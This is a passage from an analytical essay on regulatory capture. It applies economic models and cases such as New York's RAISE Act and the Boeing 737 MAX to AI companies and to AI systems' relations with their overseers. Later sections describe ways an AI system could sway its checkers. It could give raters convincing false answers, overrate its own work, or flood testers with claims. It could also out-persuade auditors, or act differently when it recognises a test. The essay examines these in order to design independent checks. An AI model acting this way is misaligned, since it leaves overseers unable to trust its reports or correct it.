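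Moss and Carpenter think that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all of them, are subject to some undue influence and so are weakly captured, but that strong capture is rare. They credit the courts, the press and the comment process, among other defenses, with preventing the worst forms. They say only that they "suspect" this, which is a judgment rather than a measured rate.

Others doubt that industry is behind most regulation. Cass Sunstein, who helped to write federal rules, says in ProMarket that the regulated firms opposed most of the new rules in the cases he describes, and he calls Stigler's main claim "a kind of fairy tale". The economist Andrei Shleifer, in the Lancieri collection, blames much bad policy on ignorance and on officials' own incentives. He argues that no competitor arranged the Food and Drug Administration's pause of a COVID-19 vaccine over a handful of blood clots.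 The agency would have suffered badly for a few more deaths from the vaccine but not at all for thousands of extra infections. He also describes how a mistaken policy can gain defenders. From 1987 to 2017, fires in the United States fell by 43 percent while the number of firefighters rose by 54 percent. Cities had begun sending fire trucks to medical emergencies, which he thinks did little good, and the firefighters' unions now make the policy impossible to reverse.

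Sunstein's evidence counts against the idea that industries usually ask for their own regulation. It is much weaker evidence against corrosive capture, because a firm that fights a rule and loses can still get it weakened later. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now probably much more common than the kind Stigler described.

The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. Most of the evidence for Stigler shows that firms influence rules, meaning that the loss C in Moss and Carpenter's formula is often above zero. Strong capture requires C to be larger than everything else the rule achieves. Both camps would be right about an agency that loses half its arguments with industry but still prevents thousands of deaths.

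It is harder to show that strong capture is rare than that some influence is common. Moss and Carpenter argue that careful research has cast doubt on some of the most celebrated cases of capture. But those may be the cases with the most publicity rather than the most capture, so doubts about them may not show that strong capture is rare. Moss and Carpenter also set a demanding standard of proof, so they would have found few proven cases even if strong capture were fairly common.

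### What to expect before looking

The record supports a rough expectation that an industry will take part in nearly everything its government regulator does and get some of what it asks for. Some weak capture would be unsurprising. We should not assume strong capture without evidence about the particular agency, and no figure for how often it occurs has any real support.

It follows that a rule's being good for industry should change our minds very little. Suppose, purely for illustration, that we start by giving an agency a 10 percent chance of being captured. Suppose also that 90 percent of captured agencies would issue a rule that pleased the industry, but that 60 percent of uncaptured ones would too. After seeing such a rule, the probability of capture rises to

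0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.14.

Evidence of how the industry got the rule can raise the probability of capture much more. Suppose investigators would find letters showing improper pressure at 30 percent of captured agencies and 3 percent of the others. Finding such letters would then raise the same 10 percent probability to 53 percent.

The starting point should also vary with the agency's circumstances. The studies of comments suggest more suspicion is warranted where nearly all the commenters are businesses and Congress is paying little attention, and the study of utilities suggests the same where voters have no direct say. A new agency for AI companies could begin with any combination of these conditions. All of this evidence concerns organizations that lobby governments, so it provides no initial estimate of how often an AI system sways the people and programs that check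 it.

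## AI companies and the governments that regulate them

AI companies lobby governments much as railroads and airlines did. They have money, lawyers, jobs to offer and technical knowledge that officials lack. If they use these to turn regulation away from the public interest, this is ordinary capture by firms, which existing theory covers. It is harder to study than the older cases because there has been so little AI regulation. In early 2024, no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI systems, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject.

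### What policy experts reported

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts how the AI industry was influencing US policy. They held 17 interviews, mostly with people from Congress, universities and think tanks in the United States, and a few with researchers in Europe. They did not contact anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewees looked at a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

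| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Money and computing power that shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
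| Media capture | Sponsored articles, shared events and friendly contacts | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or favors such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can read | 1 |

Interviewees gave several examples of agenda-setting. Companies warned officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and they published voluntary safety policies that could become templates for law. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics.

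Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors. One of the three, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Another expert said that AI companies had no reason to build barriers yet because they had not managed to commercialize their products. That reason is much weaker now, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning huge stock market listings by June 2026, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

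Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had. The study counts what a small, hand-picked group of experts reported after seeing a list that may have prompted them. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting don't establish that it changed any rules. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they could easily have disagreed about whether a given rule served the public.

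The ranking also covers only early 2024, when donations came near the bottom, although one more expert expected them to become important. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few executives and investors have since given over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

### Capture in news reports

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map the full range of tactics. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation and combined what they learned with research on industries such as tobacco, oil and drugs. Their taxonomy has 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate.

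They then applied it to 100 news articles. They drew 25 from the experts' own collection and 75 from Reuters, covering three periods between October 2023 and March 2025 when governments were holding AI summits or negotiating the European Union's AI Act. Two team members read each article separately and recorded the mechanisms they saw. At first they agreed completely on only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35. They settled these differences by discussion and dropped any label that either of them thought had too little evidence.

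The final count was 249 instances, and 89 of the 100 articles contained at least one. Influence over debate and evasion of the law were the most common categories. About half the articles also contained an argument that served to justify the industry's conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

These figures describe news coverage and depend heavily on which articles the team chose. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but 3 percent of those from Reuters. The lower figure is not evidence of less lobbying, because a private meeting with an official rarely makes the news, whereas a lawsuit or a speech often does.

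The taxonomy also uses "capture" much more broadly than Carpenter and Moss define it. One of its most frequent mechanisms is disregard for existing law. A company that copies books without permission may be breaking copyright law, but it has not thereby captured the copyright office, as it might by pressuring the office to ignore the copying. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which their data cannot justify.

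### Who brings evidence to regulators

Public comments on proposed rules allow a more precise test of information capture, in which a firm gains control over an overseer through the volume or complexity of the information it supplies. If AI companies were doing this through comments, their submissions should contain more technical evidence than other commenters' submissions.

Tran and colleagues studied comments about AI in 40 federal dockets, the public files that agencies open when they propose a rule or ask for information. After removing duplicates and anything under two pages, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length. By their estimates, a comment of typical length contains about 4 citations if it comes from a business, 7 if it comes from a trade association, and 9 or 10 if it comes from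 a university or civil society group. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, while businesses mostly cited websites.

Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and only 10 of those 38 were businesses. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

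The word "alone" matters because companies can also reach officials through lobbyists, the press and testimony to Congress. Trade associations, which represent many of the same firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did, so the industry as a whole documented its claims better than the figure for businesses suggests. A count of citations would also miss a company's own test results if it reported them without a source, and these may be the claims an agency is least able to check. Many of the dockets have not led to a rule, so nobody can yet tell whether the evidence influenced the agencies.

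### Two opposite accusations

Critics accuse AI companies both of wanting too much regulation and of wanting too little.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the first accusation, entry-barrier capture. It borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, who both gain from a ban on legal liquor sales. The Baptists disapprove of drinking, and the bootleggers sell liquor illegally. Here the Baptists are advocates of AI safety, many of whom the institute considers sincere, and the bootleggers are large AI companies that can afford to comply with rules their smaller rivals cannot. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, similarly expects laws written for a particular technology to protect established firms, and would rather rely on general law against fraud and other harms.

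The institute's evidence is mostly about motive. The institute says that prices for AI models, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, so the leading companies would gain from less competition. That doesn't show that any company obtained a rule for this purpose. How heavily a rule burdens small companies also depends on how legislators write it. If complying costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. If the rule covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and the smallest company covered pays about 2 percent of its revenue.

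The second accusation is corrosive capture. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. The institute says large parts of the industry fought even this limited bill, although the federal government had by then accepted an approach to regulation based on the industry's expertise.

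*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how AI companies develop privacy technologies, evaluations and methods for making systems behave as intended, and present them as answers to public concerns. It argues that these techniques also work as "mechanisms of legal influence". As Tran and colleagues summarize the argument, technical claims about safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favor the companies. For example, a company might tell legislators that its own tests already cover a danger and that a legal duty would add nothing. Sometimes this will be true, so the argument gives a reason to investigate but doesn't prove capture by itself.

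Both accusations can apply to the same rule. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require whatever it already does. The company then has nothing new to pay for, while its competitors have to catch up. Such a rule could be too weak to protect the public and still keep newcomers out.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a good case for the three tests because its text changed after the legislature first passed it. The act requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. The table compares the two versions, using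 A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) and two articles on the legal news site Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act* and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

| Provision | First version | Final version | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Frees companies with high costs but lower revenue |
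| Penalties | Higher | Lower | Looser |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 | Stricter |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Oversight office | None | New state office that can write rules | Probably stricter |

The first test requires a checkable model of the public interest. If the benchmark is what elected majorities chose, there was no clear departure, because the same legislature passed both versions. A critic could instead argue that the higher penalties would have prevented more harm than they caused. That claim is testable, but the law is not yet in force and nobody has the figures, so the accusation does not yet pass this test.

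It also fails the second test, which concerns the direction in which policy moved. Lower penalties suit AI companies, but the changes went in both directions. The new revenue threshold also helps young companies more than established ones, which is the opposite of what an entry barrier does.

The third test concerns intent and action, and the evidence for it is partly good. Part of the industry plainly opposed the RAISE Act and acted on its opposition. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-sponsored the act, entered a race for Congress in October 2025. Super PACs, which can raise unlimited money for election spending, then attacked his campaign with funds from OpenAI investors. One early advertisement said that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Groups backed by Anthropic defended him, and the two sides together spent more than $15 million, WUWM reports.

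It is much less clear that this opposition changed the law. The advertisements were about a seat in Congress, and they seem mainly to have made Bores better known. Mondaq attributes the revenue threshold to Hochul, who wanted New York's law to match California's. Companies may well have lobbied her too, but anyone alleging capture would have to show that they did. On this evidence, the accusation meets only the intent and action part of the third test.

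The industry's aims are even clearer in the fight over whether states may regulate AI at all. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a provision overriding state AI rules to a budget bill, but it was removed after resistance from both parties, according to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’*. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* notes that the order lacks the force of an act of Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose main funders include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants Congress to replace state rules with a single national set.

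This is open evidence of intent, but federal legislation had stalled by June 2026, so there was no captured law to examine. A strict enough national standard could also serve the public better than fifty different state ones. The industry is divided, and even one company can appear on both sides. Futurism's *Groups Set Up to Shill AI and Data Centers* reports that Anthropic has backed a group that wants to preserve the states' right to regulate. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts OpenAI's state-by-state strategy with its president's support for a super PAC that seeks to override the states.

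### What a company wants and what its system does

A company's lobbying reveals little about how its AI system behaves toward the people who check it. The company may want lenient rules because compliance costs money and can delay a product. The system has no financial stake in the rules, and its behavior under testing comes largely from its training. A company that spends millions lobbying for regulation could still release a system that gives its raters convincing but false answers.

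If an AI system's answers misled the company's own testers, the company would be a victim of the error, even if the favorable test results later helped it with a regulator. Donations and meetings with officials are therefore evidence about the company, but judging the system requires observing what it does when its overseers cannot easily check its answers.

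## Dependence on the regulated party for information

Much of what an overseer knows about a firm or an AI system comes from the firm or system itself. The regulated party can gain influence this way without paying for it, sometimes even when everyone involved is honest.

### Hiding, slanting and flooding

Suppose a chemical plant tests its valves twelve times in a year and finds a leak twice. It could leave those two results out of its report to the inspector. It could include them but call the leaks minor and blame the cold weather. Or it could describe all twelve results correctly but include them among 40,000 pages of maintenance records.

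A plant that leaves test results out of what it gives an inspector is hiding hard information, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, and she can find the missing results if she has the right to see the original test log. The log won't help her much if the plant discloses leaks but calls them minor, because the dispute is then over how much they matter. The plant's judgment is soft information, and to assess it she needs her own measurements or another expert's opinion. If the plant instead sends her 40,000 pages that omit nothing and contain nothing false, demanding more disclosure would only give her more to read.

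*A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes a possible case of slanted information. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride in 1974, it relied on an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. A report for Congress found similar overestimates for cotton dust, lead and formaldehyde. Firms may have found cheaper methods once they had to comply, but the errors all favoured industry.

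Slanted information also complicates a test that Lancieri and Zingales propose for spotting capture. They reason that an effective consumer protection must hurt the industry a little, so a rule that draws no complaints is probably useless or worse. But when an industry claims that a rule costs it four times the true figure, the rule looks tougher than it is. Lancieri and Zingales also describe "epistemological capture", in which officials see mostly the evidence that favors an industry and come to believe that its preferred policy serves the public. They think this is harder to identify than influence through money or jobs, because the officials are usually acting in good faith.

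### Wagner on excessive information

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how a party can gain control of a rule by flooding the agency with information. A US agency must consider every comment on a proposed rule, and nothing limits how long or technical a comment may be. Appeals courts restrict the length and type size of lawyers' briefs, and a trial judge can exclude evidence that repeats what the jury has already heard. Wagner calls the lack of such limits in rulemaking "filter failure". The parties pay nothing for the agency's reading time, and court rulings encourage them to submit too much rather than too little.

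The volume of information burdens the industry's opponents as well as the agency. At 30 pages an hour, one person needs more than eight weeks of full-time work to read 10,000 pages. A company with millions of dollars at stake can pay for that, but an environmental group with one scientist may not be able to. The group also has to persuade its donors that an obscure technical dispute matters. If it drops out, nobody picks out the important issues or challenges doubtful claims, and any threat of a lawsuit comes mainly from the industry. The agency may then concede some points without being convinced.

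Wagner argues that this can happen to officials who are determined to resist, and even when the dominant party isn't trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss would not count accidental flooding as capture, because they require intent, although the resulting rule might be just as bad. Wagner suggests that judges should defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has scrutinized its rule, and that the government could appoint advocates for groups that can't afford to take part. It is doubtful that AI companies use comments to flood agencies, since Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence than most other commenters.

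### McCarty on complexity

Filtering information won't help an agency that lacks the expertise to understand what remains. The political scientist Nolan McCarty models this problem in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In his model, the firm knows much more than the agency about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. As policy becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants.

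A tougher agency may not solve this problem. McCarty finds that when the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself, because the agency could use the results against it. An AI company that expects a bad test result to block a product would have a similar reason not to run the test.

An earlier chapter by McCarty, *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), describes the options reformers debated after the financial crisis of 2007. Some wanted to break up the large banks and restrict what they could sell, and others wanted the government to leave the industry's structure alone. The Dodd-Frank Act took a middle course by keeping the structure and giving the agencies more capacity and power. McCarty's later model suggests that this course is weakest where an agency can get the expertise it needs only from the banks.

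An article on ProMarket recommends simple rules because complex ones make regulators depend on the industry. However, simple rules sort cases crudely. New York can check an AI company's revenue without understanding its models, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

### Soft capture

In Agrell and Gautier's model, as in Laffont and Tirole's, a government buys from a firm that knows whether its own costs are low or high, and employs a regulator to find out which. The regulator can find out for itself, but an investigation costs it m. The government can see whether the regulator has submitted a report but not how accurate it is or who prepared it, so it pays the regulator m for any report.

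The firm then offers the regulator a free report that is less accurate than the one the regulator would have produced. The regulator passes it on and keeps the m. A low-cost firm also gains, because the less the government knows, the more rent the firm can earn by threatening to pose as a high-cost one. Neither side has promised or paid the other anything, so an investigator would find no bargain between them.

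The government has to pay the regulator enough to investigate the firm, even though the investigation never takes place. Any information about the firm's costs reduces its rent, so the firm provides a mediocre report only to prevent a better one. If the regulator could no longer afford to investigate, the firm would stop reporting.

Suppose the two types of firm are equally likely and their costs differ by 12 a unit. The first unit is worth 120 more to the public than it costs a low-cost firm to make, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. Let μ be the chance that a report names the right type, so a report with μ = 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. For accuracies between 0.5 and 0.9, a report whose quality the government knows improves the public's position by

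36 × (1/(μ(1 − μ)) − 4).

The table applies this to a firm's report with an accuracy of 0.8 and a regulator's report with an accuracy of 0.9. The gains shown do not subtract the regulator's pay.

| What the government relies on | Accuracy | Gain to the public | Rent of a low-cost firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.5 | 0 | 1,152 |
| Firm's report, recognized as the firm's | 0.8 | 81 | 828 |
| Firm's report, mistaken for the regulator's | 0.8 | −100 | 256 |
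| Regulator's own report | 0.9 | 256 | 128 |

The firm's report is useful as long as the government knows it comes from the firm. If the government mistakes it for the regulator's work, the public is worse off than with no report at all. When the government trusts a report of low costs, it offers terms that a high-cost firm can't accept. The firm wrongly reports low costs twice as often as the regulator would, so the public goes without the product too often.

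To get the better report, the government has to pay for accuracy. The firm's later choice between contracts reveals its type, so the government can pay a bonus whenever that choice confirms the report. Investigating raises the regulator's chance of a bonus from 0.8 to 0.9, so the bonus must be ten times m to make the work worthwhile. The regulator earns it nine times in ten, at an average cost of 9m. (Agrell and Gautier's formula counts the full 10m, which makes accuracy look slightly more expensive.)

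The government should therefore accept the firm's report if

81 − m > 256 − 9m and 81 − m > 0,

which is true when m is between about 22 and 81. If an investigation costs 10, paying for accuracy leaves the public with 166, and accepting the firm's report leaves it with only 71. If an investigation costs 25, the figures are 31 and 56, so the government does better to tolerate soft capture. Above 81, it should do without a regulator. These figures assume that nobody can bribe the regulator not to investigate. A low-cost firm would pay up to 128 for that, so the possibility of bribes makes accuracy more expensive and soft capture easier to justify.

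A regulator's expertise matters here even when the regulator doesn't use it. If an investigation costs 25, the firm could let the accuracy of its report fall to about 0.79 before the government would do better to pay the regulator to investigate. If the regulator were less capable, the firm could submit a less accurate report without prompting an investigation.

Agrell and Gautier call the firm's information biased, but in their equations it is only noisier, and its errors favor the firm no more often than they hurt it. They also assume that the government knows how accurate both reports are. A regulator that unknowingly accepts slanted figures could do much more harm than the second row of the table suggests.

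The paper that models soft capture gives examples of it but no systematic evidence that it is common. In 2001, when the Swedish government wanted rules on the quality of electricity supply, the regulator endorsed the industry association's own voluntary scheme of refunds for power cuts. Parliament later pressed for independent rules, and the regulator's 2005 proposal drew on that scheme's structure and amounts. The model predicts this, although the regulator may also have thought the scheme was a good one.

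### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused new flight-control software, MCAS, to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorize a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on the agency's behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. The FAA left much of the detailed work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, eventually including the safety assessment that covered the MCAS flight-control software.

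Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speeds and to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. It later extended the software to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials about it. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022. The training officials left MCAS out of their report, and the pilots' manuals didn't mention it. Boeing had a large financial interest in keeping training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator sessions.

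The training decision looks much like capture by Carpenter and Moss's three tests. The law requires safe aircraft, the decision departed from that standard in Boeing's favor, and Boeing's employees acted to bring it about. But their definition also requires the diversion to be consistent or repeated, and this was one decision about one aircraft. A House committee's 2020 investigation came closer to showing a pattern. It found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists after Boeing objected, for example over how well the plane's rudder cables were protected from engine debris.

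A lack of capacity explains the FAA's reliance on Boeing's staff better than capture does. Congress had encouraged delegation for years. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA clearly couldn't have checked everything itself, though agencies have reason to overstate such figures and it could have taken back only the most dangerous items. To call the delegation capture, a critic would have to show that Boeing or its industry obtained it at the public's expense.

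The case therefore involves both deception and weak capacity at the FAA, and the weak capacity made the deception harder to notice. Approvals by Boeing's employees legally counted as the FAA's own, which is close to the situation in the third row of the table. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that addressed both problems by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and giving the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

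### Who supplies the evidence about AI

Governments already depend on AI companies in a similar way. Much of the published evidence about a new AI system's safety comes from tests that its developer chose, ran and reported. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports, but the developer will still be the first to know whether an incident has happened. A developer could leave out an embarrassing test, describe a failure as minor, or publish hundreds of pages that few officials have time to read.

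The company may in turn depend on its own AI systems for this information. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far AI had automated its research, based on ratings by its own models. If those models overrate work that resembles their own, the index will be too high, and rerunning them will repeat the error. Outside researchers could test for this by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' scores.

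Regulators may also come to depend on the industry's products. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply its chatbot to US federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency. If an agency used a company's chatbot to summarize comments on rules for that company, it would be reading what the company's product had selected. The summaries could leave out something important even if nobody intended it.

Tran and colleagues' study shows why such tools are attractive and one way to use them safely. They had Anthropic's Claude classify 2,714 cited sources that simpler methods could not. They accepted its answers only for the 1,355 sources where it reported high confidence, and classified the other 1,359 by hand. They then checked 623 of the accepted answers against the sources and found 620 correct. Without that check, they would have been relying solely on Claude's own confidence ratings to decide which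 of its answers to trust.

An AI system can also be the main source of evidence about its own work. If it writes 5,000 lines of code and a summary of what they do, a busy tester may read only the summary. As in the soft capture model, the tester saves effort by accepting lower-quality information that the system supplies. An important difference is that the system, unlike the firm in the model, need not gain anything from this.

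### AI systems as persuaders

An AI system might also influence an overseer by arguing with her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, C. Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how persuasive such systems are. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people recruited online. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of people who had a neutral chat.

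| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

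The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion, though 13 averages are too few to rely heavily on that figure. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on human checkers.

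This resembles the flooding Wagner describes, except that these participants changed their minds, at least for a while, whereas an overworked official may give in without being persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but their experiments did not test this. Their participants were members of the public giving opinions on political questions, most of which have no answer to look up. A tester who wants to know whether a program deletes the wrong files can run it. She may also have to show her evidence to a colleague, and she can take longer than the 14 minutes that conversations typically lasted in the three policy experiments.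 The AI systems in the study were also told to persuade, which a system under test normally would not be.

Knowledge seems to give only modest protection. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones. The effect fades, but that helps little if an overseer approves a system while she is still convinced. Experiments with trained testers, real evidence and a known right answer would be more informative than further studies of voters.

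### What independent measurement can do

Regulators' dependence on firms for information is arguably the form of industry influence that carries over best to AI systems. It requires no money, job offers or promises, and an AI system already produces much of the material its overseers read.

Unlike the prospect of a job, this kind of influence weakens as soon as the overseer can get the information another way. Suppose an AI system reports that all 1,000 programs it has written work, when 100 of them fail. An overseer who runs 50 chosen at random has about a 0.5 percent chance of missing every failure. She doesn't need to understand how the system works or why its report was wrong. An AI company can also test a system by giving copies of it the same task a thousand times under slightly different conditions.

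Random checks work less well when failures are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 programs fail, a sample of 50 will miss them all about 60 percent of the time. The check must also be independent in practice. A second AI judge trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, and a system that can recognize a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

Oversight is hardest in the cases McCarty models, where nobody outside the regulated party knows enough to judge its answers. Running a program will show whether it deletes the wrong files, but no test that quick will show whether a 200-page plan for a new drug is sound. As AI systems take on more work that is this hard to check, their overseers will need to keep some experts who can do the work without AI, even if those experts check only a small part of the systems' output.

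## The revolving door between regulators and firms

An agency that wants to check a firm's claims independently needs people who understand the industry. Firms want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, report that a US patent examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, at 2024 salaries. A patent attorney in private practice can start at $160,000.

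Many officials leave regulators for the industry they oversaw, and some people move the other way, a pattern known as the revolving door. The usual worry is that an official will go easy on a firm she hopes to join, but she might instead be tough on it to show how capable she is.

### What firms are hiring

An official's behavior should depend on what she thinks firms want from her.

| Why firms hire officials | What an ambitious official does | What researchers should find |
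|---|---|---|
| To reward leniency | Goes easy on likely employers | Softer decisions for the firm that later hires her |
| For skill and knowledge | Learns the work and shows it | Tougher or more accurate decisions by those who leave |
| For contacts | Gets to know senior colleagues | Less effort on cases, and jobs that involve dealing with the agency |
| For mastery of complicated rules | Favors complicated rules | More departures when regulation is most intense |

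An official could do several of these at once. The economist Yeon-Koo Che combined the first two in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1995). In his model, the prospect of a job in industry can make an official acquire expertise before she investigates a firm, and can also tempt her to favor the firm afterward. He found that a government may do best to tolerate some collusion, because the chance of being rewarded for hiding evidence can prompt officials to look harder for it.

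It is hard to tell whether law firms hire former regulators for their contacts or their skill. An article on ProMarket compares the firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, with the firms that sue companies on behalf of investors. Both kinds of work need similar knowledge, and the leading investors' firm earns about as much per lawyer as the leading defense firm. Yet SEC lawyers don't move to the investors' side, as some of them should if firms wanted only legal knowledge. The value of contacts at the agency would explain this pattern, but so would lawyers' own preferences about whom to represent.

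### A job offer that everyone can see

A firm that wants to reward leniency with a job has to persuade the official that it will keep its promise. Laffont and Tirole assumed that such promises would be kept. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) argues that a promise of a job is credible in a way that a promise of a bribe usually isn't, because other officials can see whom the firm hired.

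In their model, a firm brings a new product to an agency in each period, and a different official examines it each time. If the product is dangerous, the official finds proof, which she can sometimes hide at some loss to herself. If she reports nothing, the government approves the product, and the firm may then hire her.

Suppose an approval is worth 20 to the firm, half of all products are dangerous, and officials can hide the proof for one dangerous product in five. Leniency then gets the firm an extra approval in one period out of ten, worth 2 per period on average. In return, the firm pays a premium b above the market salary whenever an official reports nothing. It pays this premium in six periods out of ten, because it also has to reward officials who honestly found nothing.

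If the firm breaks its promise, it saves b once, but later officials notice and report honestly. Suppose the firm values a gain in the next period at 90 percent of the same gain today. All its future periods together are then worth nine times one period, so it keeps its promise only if

b ≤ 9 × (2 − 0.6b), or b ≤ 2.81.

If an official loses 0.5 by hiding the proof, the firm can easily offer her enough to make up for it. But a firm that rarely deals with the agency, and so values the next occasion at only 10 percent, could credibly promise no more than 0.21, which officials would turn down.

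The promise of a hidden bribe is less credible than the promise of a job, because later officials never learn whether the firm paid. The firm therefore loses nothing by cheating, and the current official knows it. If the firm pays in advance, she can keep the money and report the danger anyway. Paying her openly would invite an investigation, but the firm can hire her openly and say it wanted her expertise. That may even be true, and nobody needs to have discussed leniency.

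Banning all officials from joining the industry would stop this kind of capture, but it would also waste expertise. De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a conditional ban, which keeps officials out of the industry only if their report favored the firm. The table continues the example, in which a dangerous product causes harm of 30. As in the earlier example of Laffont and Tirole's model, each $1 of public money costs the public an extra $1.

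| Policy | Public benefit if an official's expertise is worth 1 to industry | Public benefit if it is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Open door, capture tolerated | 9.95 | 11.95 |
| Open door, with a reward for reporting danger | 9.84 | 11.84 |
| Ban for all officials | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Ban only after a favorable report | 10.50 | 11.50 |

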